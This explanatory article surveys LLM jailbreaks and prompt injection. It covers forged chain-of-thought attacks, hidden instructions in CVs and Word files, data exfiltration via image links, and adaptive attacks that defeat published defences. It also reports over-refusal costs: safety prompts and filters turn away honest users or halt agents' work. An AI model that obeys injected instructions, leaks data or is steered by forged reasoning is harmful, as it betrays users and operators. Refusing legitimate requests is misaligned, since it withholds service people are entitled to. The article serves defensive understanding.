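Newer models are much harder to jailbreak. OpenAI reports that, in its tests of jailbreaks that seek help with hacking, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These refusals came from the models' training, without a classifier. The comparison may overstate Astra's advantage, because OpenAI built at least some of its fixed jailbreak tests from attacks designed to beat earlier models.

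OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also covers attackers that read the model's answers and change their approach over several turns. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of the attacker's attempts. Astra did better than earlier models against attackers quite different from those used in its training.

Another test in the system card is closer to the travel company's problem. When users tried to override system or developer instructions, Astra resisted 99.99% of the time. Rules given in a prompt held better than refusals trained into the model, probably because the conflict is visible in the text when a user contradicts the operator, whereas a hacking request requires a judgement about harm. The attacks came from GPT-Red, and OpenAI trains Astra to resist attackers of that kind, so a person with a new idea might succeed more often. Even so, the result is strong evidence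 that a plain rule in a system prompt can now withstand a great many direct attempts to override it.

Anthropic's main public figures for Claude Fable 5 cover the model together with its classifiers. SC Media reports that a public bug bounty, which pays people to find weaknesses, drew about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviour. Two narrow jailbreaks worked, on tasks that Anthropic described as simpler and useful for defence as well as attack. The attempts averaged 36 seconds each, so most can't have involved much thought.

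People can disagree about which safeguard a jailbreak has defeated. When a researcher shared examples of apparently dangerous output from Fable 5, Anthropic replied that overcoming the model's refusals does not disable its separate safeguards, according to SecurityWeek. The company also found that Fable 5 had not produced some of the examples, and that the rest contained only general information that was already public.

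Breadth is one of the four criteria in the draft severity scale that Anthropic published after the "fix this code" episode. A technique that works on only one software flaw scores zero for breadth. A jailbreak that adds nothing to an attacker's existing tools scores zero overall, so the rating depends on the date. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software, would have been serious in December 2021 but would score zero today, because every scanner now detects that flaw.

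This scale suits a developer worried about hacking better than it suits a travel company. A thief who wants refunds from the travel company only needs a jailbreak that works on its refund rule. A report that nobody has found a universal jailbreak, which might break every rule in the company's prompt, should therefore give little reassurance to an operator with only one rule worth breaking.

### What a stricter prompt costs

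Operators often respond to a successful jailbreak by tightening the prompt. How much this can achieve depends on how closely the attack resembles an honest request. Let A(x) be the share of attackers' messages that are x, H(x) the share among honest users who ask about the same subject, and r(x) the probability that the model refuses x. The gap between the two groups' refusal rates is then

Σ [A(x) − H(x)] r(x) ≤ ½ Σ |A(x) − H(x)|.

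The right-hand side measures how different the two groups' messages are, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). If this difference is 0.3, a prompt that makes the model refuse 90% of attackers must also make it refuse at least 60% of these honest users. If the attackers copy honest messages exactly, the model has to refuse both groups at the same rate, however well the operator words the prompt.

Luo and colleagues measured this trade-off on nine models. They wrapped each request in a safety prompt with an instruction to put safety above helpfulness and two worked examples. They also wrote safe requests that resembled the harmful ones, for example by replacing a bomb with a cake shaped like a bomb. The table shows the percentage of requests each model answered, without and then with the safety prompt.

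| Model | HILL attacks answered | Safe requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 98 → 20 | 74 → 56 |
| GPT-4o | 92 → 38 | 64 → 56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90 → 68 | 80 → 70 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 92 → 42 | 84 → 40 |
| Average of all nine | 91 → 41 | 75 → 58 |

Without the safety prompt, the models answered the disguised harmful requests more often than the safe ones. They seem to have reacted to alarming words more than to what the user wanted. (The list of refusal phrases may exaggerate this, since it also catches some replies that merely mention illegality near the beginning.)

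Luo and colleagues call such defences unreliable, but these averages are more favourable to the safety prompt. It stopped about half the attacks and lowered helpfulness by 17 points on requests chosen to look suspicious. Helpfulness would probably fall much less on questions about luggage. The rarer attacks are, the more honest people the prompt turns away for each attack it stops. Among 1,000 requests that look like these, of which ten are attacks, it would stop about five more attacks and turn away about 165 more honest people. The test was also static, meaning that nobody rewrote the attacks to get round the new prompt.

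The travel company can avoid part of the problem because its refund limit doesn't depend on anyone's motives. If a thief copied the bereaved customer's letter word for word, the assistant should answer both letters by stating the limit and passing the case to staff. If the company instead told the assistant to make exceptions for genuine hardship, it would have to tell the two letters apart, and no stricter wording could help it do so.

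Better training can make a model refuse fewer harmless requests without making it less safe. OpenAI reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than its predecessors and also refuses fewer harmless ones. But when harmful and harmless requests look the same, a model needs information from outside the message to tell them apart. For hacking tasks that are part of a security professional's ordinary work, Anthropic says the difference between legitimate and harmful use lies in who is doing the work and with what authorisation. OpenAI has trained Astra to refuse more when an account looks high-risk, so most users don't face the extra caution.

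Without such information, a developer has to choose which users to refuse. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut Fable 5's blocks on biology by about 85% because they had stopped too many legitimate requests, but kept blocking dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology.

### Control of the system prompt

Someone who can edit the system prompt doesn't need a jailbreak to break its rules. Wei and colleagues took a role-play attack from a public website and sent it to GPT-4 as a user's message, and it failed on every request. When they used it as the system prompt instead, it succeeded on 53% of requests to GPT-4 and 88% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo. Models give priority to the system prompt, which strengthens a harmful prompt placed there as well as a safety prompt.

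The travel company's rule is even easier to remove, because the model hasn't been trained to refuse requests that break it. An employee with access to the file, or an intruder with that employee's stolen password, could change $100 to $10,000. The assistant would then follow its instructions and pay the larger refunds.

A thief who wants malware can rent the same model from its developer and write his own system prompt, so he doesn't need the company's file. That leaves only the developer's trained refusals and classifiers to stop him. If he runs an open model on his own computer, he can leave out the classifiers too.

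## How prompt injection turns data into commands

Unlike a jailbreak, a prompt injection often makes a victim of the person in the chat window.

Suppose a customer asks the assistant whether her hotel in Lisbon has agreed to a late check-in. A fraudster has broken into the hotel's email account and added a few lines to its reply. The attack takes five steps:

1. The model writes a request to search the company's inbox for the hotel's name.
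2. Ordinary software runs the search, puts a tool tag around the hotel's email and adds it to the end of the sequence.
3. The model now processes a single sequence that contains the company's two rules, the customer's question and the email. The email agrees to a check-in at midnight. It then asks for the guest's full booking record, including her passport number, at a new address for registrations.
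4. The model calculates what comes next. The request in the email makes a lookup in the booking system more likely, much as it would if the customer had asked for one, and this time the model writes the lookup.
5. The software fetches the record, and the model has it sent to the new address. The customer reads that she can check in at midnight.

Nothing in the chat window looks wrong to the customer. The assistant hasn't clearly broken either of its rules, because the privacy rule covers other customers' bookings and this one is hers. The model's trained refusals don't help much, because hotels often have good reasons to ask for a guest's details.

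A rule against following instructions in emails would also block the legitimate requests that hotels send. The assistant can't skip the email either, because it contains the answer to the customer's question.

### The cure that works for databases

Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an attack programmers have dealt with for nearly 30 years. On the travel company's old website, a carelessly written program might take whatever a visitor types as a surname and paste it between two quotation marks inside a database command. A visitor who types a quotation mark can end the surname early, and the database then runs the rest of his text as part of the command. He may then be able to copy or change every booking.

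A parameterised query prevents this attack by keeping the command completely separate from the data. The program sends the command with a blank where the surname belongs, and the database treats whatever fills the blank only as a value to compare with other surnames. If a visitor types a command there, the database searches for a customer with that name.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C warns engineers not to expect the cure for SQL injection to work for language models. A database handles commands and data differently, so a programmer can keep them apart. A language model only predicts the next token from all the text so far. Developers can train it to favour instructions from some sources, or mark which text is data, but the underlying technology still has no such distinction. He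 thinks it very possible that nobody will ever stop prompt injection as completely as parameterised queries stop SQL injection.

Willison still holds that prompt injection and SQL injection have the same underlying problem, while David C calls the comparison dangerous. They hardly disagree about the cause. David C objects because the name is likely to make an experienced web programmer think that a complete fix exists and only needs to be applied.

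A tool tag restricts the text inside it much less than a parameterised query restricts the value in its blank. The surname in a database query can affect the result only through the comparison that the command specifies. The hotel's email has to affect the assistant's reply in ways that nobody can specify in advance, because the company doesn't know what the customer will ask or how the hotel will phrase its answer. The same calculation that lets the check-in time affect the reply can also let the request for a passport number affect it.

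David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that someone with less authority tricks into using its authority for them. Here, the fraudster can't open the booking system, so they trick the assistant, which can. Engineers can usually fix a confused deputy, but if a language model will always be somewhat confusable, they have to limit what it can do when it is confused. David C adds that if a system's owner can't accept the remaining risk, the system may not be a good use for a language model.

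### Style outweighs tags

David C's argument is about how language models work in general. It doesn't show how well a particular model keeps track of its tags, which training might improve a great deal. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell examined the internal calculations of several models to find out in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026).

A model could resist the hotel's email in two ways. It might identify the request as coming from a tool and therefore carrying no authority, however the fraudster words it. Or it might have learned in training that requests for passport numbers are often attacks. A model that relies on the second method may fail against a new attack that doesn't resemble earlier ones.

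Ye and colleagues built role probes to tell these apart. As a model processes a token, each layer produces a hidden state, a long list of numbers that represents the token in its context. A role probe is a simple classifier that estimates from the hidden state which role's tags surround the token.

The difficult part was to train the probes on tags alone. In real conversations, text inside user tags also sounds like a user, so a probe trained on conversations might learn to recognise the style. The researchers instead took 1,250 passages of ordinary web text for each model and put every passage inside each of five kinds of tag: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. The words were the same every time, so a probe could succeed only by picking up the trace that the tag had left in the hidden state. For a token t with hidden state hₜ, they then define

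CoTness(t) = P(reasoning | hₜ),

where CoT stands for "chain of thought", a reasoning model's intermediate steps. Userness and Toolness are the matching probabilities for the user and tool roles.

They first tried the probes on a short conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. With the correct tags, the model's reasoning had an average CoTness of 85%, against 3% for the user's text and 5% for the assistant's replies. The researchers then removed all the tags, and the reasoning still scored 83%. When they put the whole conversation inside user tags, the reasoning scored 85% again, with a Userness of only 2%. The probes could not have learned what reasoning sounds like, so the model itself must represent text that sounds like reasoning much as it represents text tagged as reasoning.

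In a larger test that more closely resembles the hotel's email, Ye and colleagues took 200 real conversations and moved the users' text into tool tags, as if it had come from a web page. They tested gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, Nemotron-3 and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Userness stayed between 76% and 88%, and Toolness never exceeded 20%. Userness would have fallen to almost zero if the tags had determined which role the models assigned to the text.

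Ye and colleagues conclude that the boundary between roles "does not exist in latent space", the model's internal representations. This claims a little more than the probes can show. Each probe measures the trace that tags leave on neutral text, and the results show that style can produce the same trace. The model might also encode the true tag elsewhere in the hidden state, where a different probe could detect it. If it does, the attacks in the paper suggest that the model often uses that information poorly.

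The probes may also help explain why system prompts lose influence as they get longer. The measured probability that a token belonged to the system role fell steadily with its distance from the start, and inserting extra system tags made no difference. A refund limit at the end of a very long system prompt may therefore have less authority than one near the beginning.

### Forged reasoning

A reasoning model normally acts on the conclusions of its own intermediate steps. If it identifies those steps by their style, an attacker could write fake steps that the model would treat as its own. Ye and colleagues tested this with an attack they call CoT Forgery. A second language model writes a paragraph that imitates the target's reasoning and concludes that some policy permits a harmful request. The attacker then sends the paragraph and the request in a single message, and tries only once.

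Researchers sent 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, to six OpenAI models: gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, o4-mini, and the nano, mini and full versions of GPT-5. Plain requests and standard jailbreaks succeeded between 0% and 4% of the time, though the figures for standard jailbreaks come from OpenAI's own reports. When forged reasoning was added to the requests, the success rate was about 60% overall. It exceeded 80% on the two gpt-oss models and o4-mini, and ranged from 17% to 52% on the GPT-5 models.

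A persuasive argument could have produced the same result without any confusion about roles, so the researchers tested the argument and the style separately. They first made the argument absurd, for example by having the forged text conclude that the model could explain how to make a drug because the user was wearing a green shirt. This barely changed the success rate, which was 60%, against 63% for plausible arguments. They then kept the argument but had another model rephrase it without the target's habits of wording. The success rate fell from 61% to 10%, which shows that the style mattered far more than the argument. On average, the forged reasoning even had a higher CoTness than the models' real reasoning, 79% against 68%.

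Those were jailbreaks, since the forged text arrived in a user's message. For prompt injection, the researchers gave an agent a web page to summarise and access to a file of secrets, and hid an order to upload the file in the page. Ordinary versions of the order succeeded at most 2% of the time on every model except gpt-oss-20b, where they succeeded 26% of the time. Adding forged reasoning raised the rates to between 56% and 70%. (A language model judged each attempt, and counted it as a success if the agent tried to upload the file.)

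In one attack that the paper reproduces, the user had given the agent a short safety prompt warning it not to carry out malicious commands from the page. The agent first applied the warning correctly, noting that it shouldn't upload secrets, but uploaded them after processing the forged reasoning.

### What confusion predicts

Most injections give an order without any forged reasoning, so Ye and colleagues also tested whether the Userness of an order predicts whether an agent will follow it. They wrote 212 templates around a single order to upload a file. Some templates stated that the order came from the user, and others attributed it to a different role or imitated the format of another company's chat model. The order's wording never changed, so any difference in its Userness came from the text around it.

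Across 1,000 attacks, the success rate rose almost steadily with Userness, from 2% in the lowest-scoring group to 70% in the highest. Templates that attributed the order to the user made up 24% of the total but all of the top 5% by Userness. Userness still predicted success among templates that claimed the same role, so the correlation can't be explained only by some other persuasive effect of claiming to be the user.

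Role confusion can't be the only factor in whether an attack works. The probes measured high Userness in text under tool tags, yet most of the models in the web page test ignored the ordinary order. Ye and colleagues attribute this to memorisation, meaning that the models had learned to recognise familiar attacks but not to track who was speaking. Their results fit that explanation well, since a new kind of attack succeeded where familiar ones had failed. They don't quite prove it, because a model might use its tags to some extent and still be misled by a strong enough imitation.

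The result is weaker evidence about the models that companies use now. Ye and colleagues ran the probes on four open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. A probe needs access to a model's hidden states, so the evidence about GPT-5 comes only from attacks. CoT Forgery also succeeded 74% to 92% of the time on three Chinese models, GLM-4.6, Kimi-K2-Instruct and MiniMax-M2. None of the attacks targeted GPT-6 Astra or a model from Anthropic or Google. The researchers expected further safety training to teach models to recognise forged reasoning.

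If a newer model resists the attack, it could be because the model distinguishes speakers better or because it has memorised one more pattern. The travel company can't tell which by sending the same attack again. The developer could find out by running role probes on the model, and could also use them to check whether a new training method has changed how the model represents roles.

### The lethal trifecta

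How much an attacker can steal through an injection depends on what the agent can do. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three abilities that are dangerous together: access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker could have written, and a way to send data out. The travel assistant has all three, because it can look up bookings, read suppliers' emails and send messages. Without access to bookings, it would have no passport number to give away. Without the inbox, the fraudster could not reach it through the hotel. If it could not send anything out, the passport number would stay inside the company.

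People can assemble this combination by accident. Willison is especially worried about the Model Context Protocol, a standard that lets users connect tools from different makers to one model. A tool that looks safe by itself may supply the missing ability. Sometimes a single tool supplies all the abilities. A tool for the code-hosting site GitHub could read private code and public bug reports, which anyone can write, and could publish proposed changes containing the private code.

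Ways for an agent to send data out are particularly easy to overlook. An agent that can't send email may still be able to display a picture from the web. If an injection gets it to put a stolen passport number into the picture's address, the number reaches the attacker's server when the customer's software requests the picture. *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) describes such a case from May. Microsoft let its Copilot Cowork agent send emails to the user's own inbox without approval. The user was the only recipient, but the emails could contain pictures from outside websites, so opening an email could send an attacker links to the user's stored files. The links worked without a password.

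Developers usually respond by closing the route through which the data escaped, according to Willison's 2025 article. That can stop a particular theft, but the model remains as easy to mislead as before, so the next route causes a new incident. In August 2026 Microsoft patched another Copilot flaw that the security firm Varonis had discovered. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026) describes how attackers could use a specially made link to run a prompt without the user's consent and extract private data.

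The trifecta describes the conditions for stealing data, which is often the worst thing an injection can do to a user. An injection can do other harm without all three abilities. An instruction in a hotel's email to issue a $400 refund can succeed if the agent reads the email and can issue refunds. To get a false answer, an attacker only needs the agent to read his text and produce a result that somebody trusts.

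### Hidden text in job applications

Some job applicants already use prompt injection to try to get a favourable assessment from AI screening tools. In *Understanding and Defending Against Resume-Based Prompt Injections in HR AI*, Akdemir and Levy report examples from Indeed, the recruitment website where they work. The applicants put instructions in their CVs in tiny white type, which a recruiter wouldn't notice but a language model would process with the rest of the text. Most told the AI to disregard its earlier instructions and describe the applicant as an excellent candidate, using phrases that circulate online.

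Indeed was considering using language models to score CVs from 0 to 4 against each of an employer's criteria, where 0 means the CV contains no evidence that the applicant meets the criterion. Akdemir and Levy tested ten hidden messages on five OpenAI models, with 12 ways of arranging the prompt and two response formats, for a total of 1,200 experiments. In each, they compared the scores for 485 criteria with and without the hidden message. They counted an attack as successful if it reduced the share of zeros by a statistically significant amount.

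The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded on each model.

| Model | All prompts | Least effective prompt | Most effective prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.8 | 10 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.6 | 40 | 0 |
| o3-mini | 20.8 | 60 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 48.7 | 90 | 20 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 52.1 | 100 | 0 |

A safety prompt clearly helped. Without a warning about hidden instructions, about half the attacks succeeded across the five models in several prompt arrangements, compared with 4% in the best arrangement. That arrangement put the CV in a user message, inside tags that marked it as untrusted, with a warning immediately before and after it. The warning said that this applicant was trying to manipulate the evaluation, whether or not that was true. The accusation caused no obvious problems with most of the models, but o4-mini sometimes refused to score the CV. Akdemir and Levy had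 not yet measured how their defences affected the overall quality of the scores, so an employer can't assume that the defences would leave honest applicants' results unchanged.

The researchers describe the best results as 100% robustness, which is too generous because the evaluation was static and could miss small effects. About a third of the scores were 0 to begin with. With 485 criteria, the share of zeros would have to fall by around five percentage points to pass an ordinary significance test. The researchers used a stricter test to correct for the number of comparisons, and if they corrected for all 1,200, the share would have to fall by about 11 points. A smaller effect would count as a failed attack, even though raising one or two scores could be enough to get an applicant an interview.

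None of the messages required technical skill, since an applicant needs only to copy a sentence and change the colour of the text. The most successful message claimed that the company's chief executive had personally approved the candidate, and it worked in 46.7% of the experiments that used it. A plain order to ignore all instructions worked in 16.7%, and an appeal on behalf of a charity for homeless children in 8.3%. Because Indeed had also restricted the models' output to a fixed format with a score for each criterion, a hidden message could not make them write something else, but it could still change the scores.

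The victims are the employer, who may interview the wrong person, and the honest applicants who lose a place. Akdemir and Levy point out that the applicant may not be the attacker, because a CV-writing tool could have added the hidden text without permission. They therefore prefer to make the attack fail rather than punish the applicant.

### Instructions that copy themselves

An injection in a CV has no further effect once the employer has read the result. Håkon Måløy, a Norwegian data scientist, found an injection that can spread from one document to another, and published it on 28 July 2026 in En Klype Salt's *Context Collapse, Part 3*. The injection affects Microsoft's Copilot for Word, which drafts and edits documents from source material the user supplies.

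In Måløy's example, an employee downloads a market analysis from a trusted website, not knowing that someone has broken into the site and hidden instructions in the document. She gives it to Copilot as a source for a financial report. Copilot follows the instructions, changes some of the company's figures and copies the instructions into the new report. When a colleague later uses her report as a source, Copilot can follow the instructions again, even if the original document no longer exists. The colleague has good reason to trust the report because it came from someone inside the company.

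The hidden text is white and set in eight-point type. According to The Next Web's *A hidden line in a Word doc can rewrite your numbers*, Word removes colour and font size before it passes a document to the model. Copilot therefore receives text that a person can't see on the page in the same form as the visible text.

Måløy first reported the problem to Microsoft on 6 March. On 3 April the company introduced a new version of the editing feature that stopped his original wording. On 9 April he got the attack to work again by giving it a different task, manipulating financial figures. Microsoft upgraded the underlying model to GPT-5.5 on 14 July. The next day he reproduced the attack, including the copying, on GPT-5.6, then the latest model. After 144 days without a robust fix for this class of attack, he published his findings but withheld the exact text.

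We would expect this sequence if the defences recognised particular attacks, as Ye and colleagues argue, but it doesn't prove that role confusion was the cause. It also shows that a better model doesn't automatically fix the problem. A successful demonstration can't show how far such instructions would spread in a real company, though. If people use each affected document as a source for k others, and Copilot copies the instructions with probability p each time, each affected document produces kp more on average. The number of affected documents tends to grow if kp is above 1 and fall to zero if it is below 1.

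If each document is used as a source for three new ones, Copilot has to copy the injected instructions into more than a third of them for the injection to keep spreading. If it copied them 3.77% of the time, the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's tests of indirect injection, each document would have to be used as a source for about 27 others. Those tests used different attacks, so the rate for Word could be much higher. Even at the low rate, a false number in one financial report can do harm without spreading to other documents.

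### Criminal use in 2026

Criminals had begun to experiment with prompt injection by 2026. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security firm Zscaler found websites with hidden text intended to manipulate AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. Proofpoint, another security company, describes a scam page found by Unit 42, the security research team at Palo Alto Networks. The page's code contained prompts meant to get AI systems that review advertisements to approve it. If the prompts worked, they would harm people who later saw the advertisement, even if those people never used an AI system themselves.

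*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) found injected prompts across thousands of web pages and sites. Most came from a fairly small set of templates, but there were also many rare variants. The reuse helps defenders somewhat, because a model or filter can learn to recognise a common template. It also means that the people who plant these prompts can copy them from each other, much as users share jailbreaks.

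Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that Google searched for known patterns of prompt injection in a collection of two to three billion crawled public web pages a month. The search covered static sites such as blogs and forums but not social media. It will miss new attacks that don't match known patterns, and some of the pages it finds may contain jokes or researchers' tests. Finding a hidden prompt also doesn't show that any agent obeyed it, so these searches are good evidence that people are attempting prompt injection but weak evidence of how much they have stolen.

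Proofpoint reported in July 2026 that sellers on criminal forums were advertising tools for indirect prompt injection, and described the methods as still experimental. The tools hide commands in PDFs, emails, web pages and calendar invitations, and cost $150 a month, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The advertisements don't prove that the tools work, but if one did work on the travel company's inbox, a single $400 refund would cover the price of more than two months' use.

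## What happened when attackers adapted to the defence

The travel company could buy one of those $150 tools, send its output to its own inbox and keep adding warnings to the system prompt until none of the hidden commands worked. It would then have passed a static test, but the fraudster in the hotel's email account isn't limited to the commands in that test. If his first email fails, he can work out what the prompt warns against and write one that looks different. Security researchers call him an adaptive attacker, meaning one who studies the defence, sees how it responds and changes the attack until it works.

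Many researchers who proposed defences for language models reported only tests against fixed attacks, or ran a standard attack program on a small budget. In April 2025, Zhan, Fang and colleagues adapted their attacks to eight defences and got past all eight, with success rates consistently above 50% (*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*).

### Twelve defences and four ways to search

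The largest test of this kind is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al.), released in October 2025 and later published at USENIX Security 2026. Its 14 authors include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They attacked 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero, and achieved success rates above 90% against most of them.

Nasr and colleagues ran their attacks in four ways, all following the same loop. The attacker proposes some text, scores how close it came to working, selects the most promising attempts and uses them to write the next ones.

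The gradient method uses a model's internal calculations to find which tokens to swap. It needs access to the weights, and the researchers consider it unreliable for text. In the reinforcement learning method, an attacking model runs 32 separate sessions per target. Each session has five rounds, and in each round the model sends a message and reads the reply and its score. Training then makes the model more likely to use approaches that scored well. The researchers also gave this attacker the part of each paper that explains the defence.

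In the search method, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrites earlier attempts and another model scores each one from 1 to 10. The software keeps a varied pool of attempts so that the search doesn't narrow to one idea too early, and stops after 800 queries.

The fourth method was an online contest in which more than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes by writing attacks. They could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it processed their text. Shorter attacks earned more points, which encouraged contestants to keep looking after they had found one that worked.

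### Three prompt defences

Three of the 12 defences work through the prompt. Spotlighting uses special delimiters to mark text by its source and tells the model to concentrate on the trusted part. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's task after the untrusted text to keep the model on that task. In the Lisbon example, the company's software would repeat the customer's question about late check-in after the hotel's email. The third defence, robust prompt optimisation (RPO), is meant to stop jailbreaks. A program tests a safety prompt against known attacks and adjusts the prompt's tokens until the attacks fail.

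Nasr and colleagues tested the first two on AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which an agent handles simulated tasks such as email and travel bookings. They used 80 pairs, each with a user's task and an attacker's goal. Each table cell gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, first with the benchmark's fixed wording and then after adaptive search.

| Model | No defence | Marked text | Repeated task |
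|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 → 100 | 28 → 99 | 21 → 95 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 35 → 100 | 28 → 99 | 25 → 100 |
| Meta SecAlign (70B) | 5 → 96 | 1 → 99 | 4 → 99 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0 → 75 | 0 → 47 | 0 → 69 |

People who cite the paper often mention the rise from 1% to more than 95%. The 1% was measured on Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama that its developers had trained to resist injections. That model's rate was already 5% without a prompt defence, so the low figure was mostly due to training. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, marking the text lowered the static rate only from 30% to 28%. The company would have learned from a static test alone that this prompt was nearly useless on Gemini, but the same test on Meta SecAlign would have badly misled it.

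GPT-5 Mini is an exception. Marking the text reduced the adaptive search's success rate from 75% to 47%, and the successful attacks took a median of 73.5 queries to find, compared with 14 on Gemini with the same defence. Nasr and colleagues write that the prompt defences offer no improvement over an undefended model, which doesn't fit this result very well. They may still be right, because they ran the search only once per scenario and its results vary a lot between runs. They also expect that a bigger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too. Until somebody tests that prediction, the table suggests that a simple prompt may give some extra protection to a model with good training.

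Repeating the user's task failed as a defence because many of the successful attacks presented the malicious action as a step the agent had to take to finish that task. If the hotel's email says that its system confirms late check-ins only after receiving the guest's record, reminding the model of the customer's question gives it another reason to send the record.

The optimised prompt did no better. On HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, the reinforcement learning attack succeeded against it 98% of the time and the gradient attack 96%. One successful message used one of the oldest kinds of jailbreak, asking for the information as background for a spy thriller.

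Contestants produced 265 successful attacks against marked text and 178 against the repeated task. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent, the share of submissions that succeeded rose from 28.8% with no defence to 43.7% with marking. With Grok 4, it fell from 10.9% to 2.7%. Each comparison uses a single scenario, and contestants chose how hard to try at each challenge, so neither is a good measure of marking's effect. On GPT-5 Mini, fewer than 1% of submissions succeeded with or without either prompt, but every challenge in the contest had at least one successful attack.

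Nasr and colleagues compared human contestants with the automated search on 29 scenarios that both had attempted. Together, the contestants beat all 29, while the search beat 69%. The gap is partly due to the number of contestants. Only three of them attempted every scenario. The best of the three beat 75%, and the search did better than the other two.

### Trained defences and filters

The other nine defences mostly failed as well. Three of them train the model on examples of attacks. The reinforcement learning attack beat two of these, Circuit Breakers (a defence against jailbreaks) and StruQ (a defence against injections), in every case the researchers tried. Attacks beat the third, Meta SecAlign, 96% of the time, as the table above shows. Many of the successful attacks imitated system messages, as one would expect if models judge who is speaking partly by style.

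Four more are filters that try to detect injections. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent, the search got past three of them more than 90% of the time. It got past the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time, but PIGuard also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed from 74% to 39%, so it would have stopped some attacks simply by interrupting the agent's work.

The last two defences depend on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. MELON, for example, runs the agent a second time with a different task and raises an alarm if the same tool calls appear in both runs. The search succeeded 76% of the time on Llama 3.3 when the attacking model had no description of this design. When the researchers provided one, the model soon produced a conditional attack, which asked the agent to behave innocently if its task was to summarise, and the success rate rose to 95%.

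So the weakness extends beyond prompts. All these defences rely on a model to recognise an attack, or to keep its attention on the right instructions, while it processes text that the attacker wrote. Nasr and colleagues left out designs in which the agent commits to a plan before reading any outside text, because most of their attacks could not have worked on such designs.

This attacker had advantages that a fraudster emailing the travel company would lack. The fraudster can't see the assistant's reasoning or a filter's confidence score, and 800 strange emails from one hotel would attract attention. But with a leaked copy of the system prompt, he can build his own version on the same rented model and search for attacks in private. Some of those attacks will fail against the real assistant because his version won't match it exactly. According to a benchmark from the following year, how many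 fail depends heavily on whether he has guessed the right model.

### What an attacker learns from failing

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) replayed the input sequences from 62 successful attacks. The replays worked 67.2% of the time against the same model and 11.8% of the time against a different one.

Their benchmark, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, has 21 scenarios in its main experiment. Each gives a defending model a job, such as reviewing code or drafting replies to support tickets, and includes text that the attacker controls. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and defender, in 945 battles of up to 15 rounds. The attacker remembered every earlier attempt and reply, but the defender started afresh each time, like an assistant that handles every email in a new conversation.

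In the first round, the attackers succeeded against Opus and GPT-5.4 0% of the time and against Gemini 1.0% of the time. By the fifteenth, the rates were 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8%, and they were still rising. (The conference abstract by Jain and colleagues gives slightly higher final figures, from 8.3% to 19.0%.)

That rise doesn't prove that the attackers learned, because an attack that works 1% of the time will succeed at least once in 15 independent tries 14% of the time. No attack succeeded against Opus or GPT-5.4 in 315 first rounds each, but the true rate could still be almost 1%. A separate control on three scenarios gives better evidence of learning. Attackers who could see their earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 battles, while attackers who had the same 15 tries but no memory of them won none.

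Jain and colleagues also tested a safety prompt against attackers that adapt. They added one paragraph telling the defender to trust the main part of a document over later additions that contradict it. Across six scenarios, the attack success rate fell from 40.7% to 25.9%.

Nearly all of the clear improvement came from two scenarios in which the attacker invented some authority. In one, the model had to decide whether to accept a research paper, and the attacker slipped a forged change to the reviewers' scores into the author's reply. The paragraph cut the attacker's successes from 13 in 45 to none. In a scenario about keeping a password secret, attackers won 18 of 45 battles both with and without the paragraph.

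This is evidence that a few sentences can stop a particular kind of adaptive attack, at least for 15 rounds. But a warning covers little beyond what it describes, and this one could cause problems for the travel company because hotels often send corrections. If a hotel confirms a room on Monday and writes on Tuesday that the room has flooded, an assistant that trusts the earlier message will send the guests there anyway.

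Giving the defender a memory also helped. In a test with 54 battles in each condition, attackers won 57.4% of battles against a defender with no memory of earlier rounds and 31.5% against one that remembered them. When the researchers told the attackers that the defender would remember, and adjusted the attackers' instructions accordingly, they won only 14.8%. An assistant may become more cautious after a few failed attacks, although earlier sections described experiments in which long conversations made models follow their system prompts less closely.

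The defenders in this benchmark had no tools, and attacks were scored by whether they produced forbidden output, not whether they caused harm. In one scenario, an attack succeeded if a referral code appeared in any reply, even a reply to the attacker's own ticket. The overall success rates therefore depend a good deal on the scoring, and a broader check for forbidden text raises the total from 108 successes to 152. The scoring hardly affects the comparison between attackers with and without memory.

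### More attacks in training, weaker agents

To prepare a model for new attack wording, developers usually run an attack program against it, keep every injection that works and train the model to resist them all. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that training on a larger collection of injections can produce a weaker agent.

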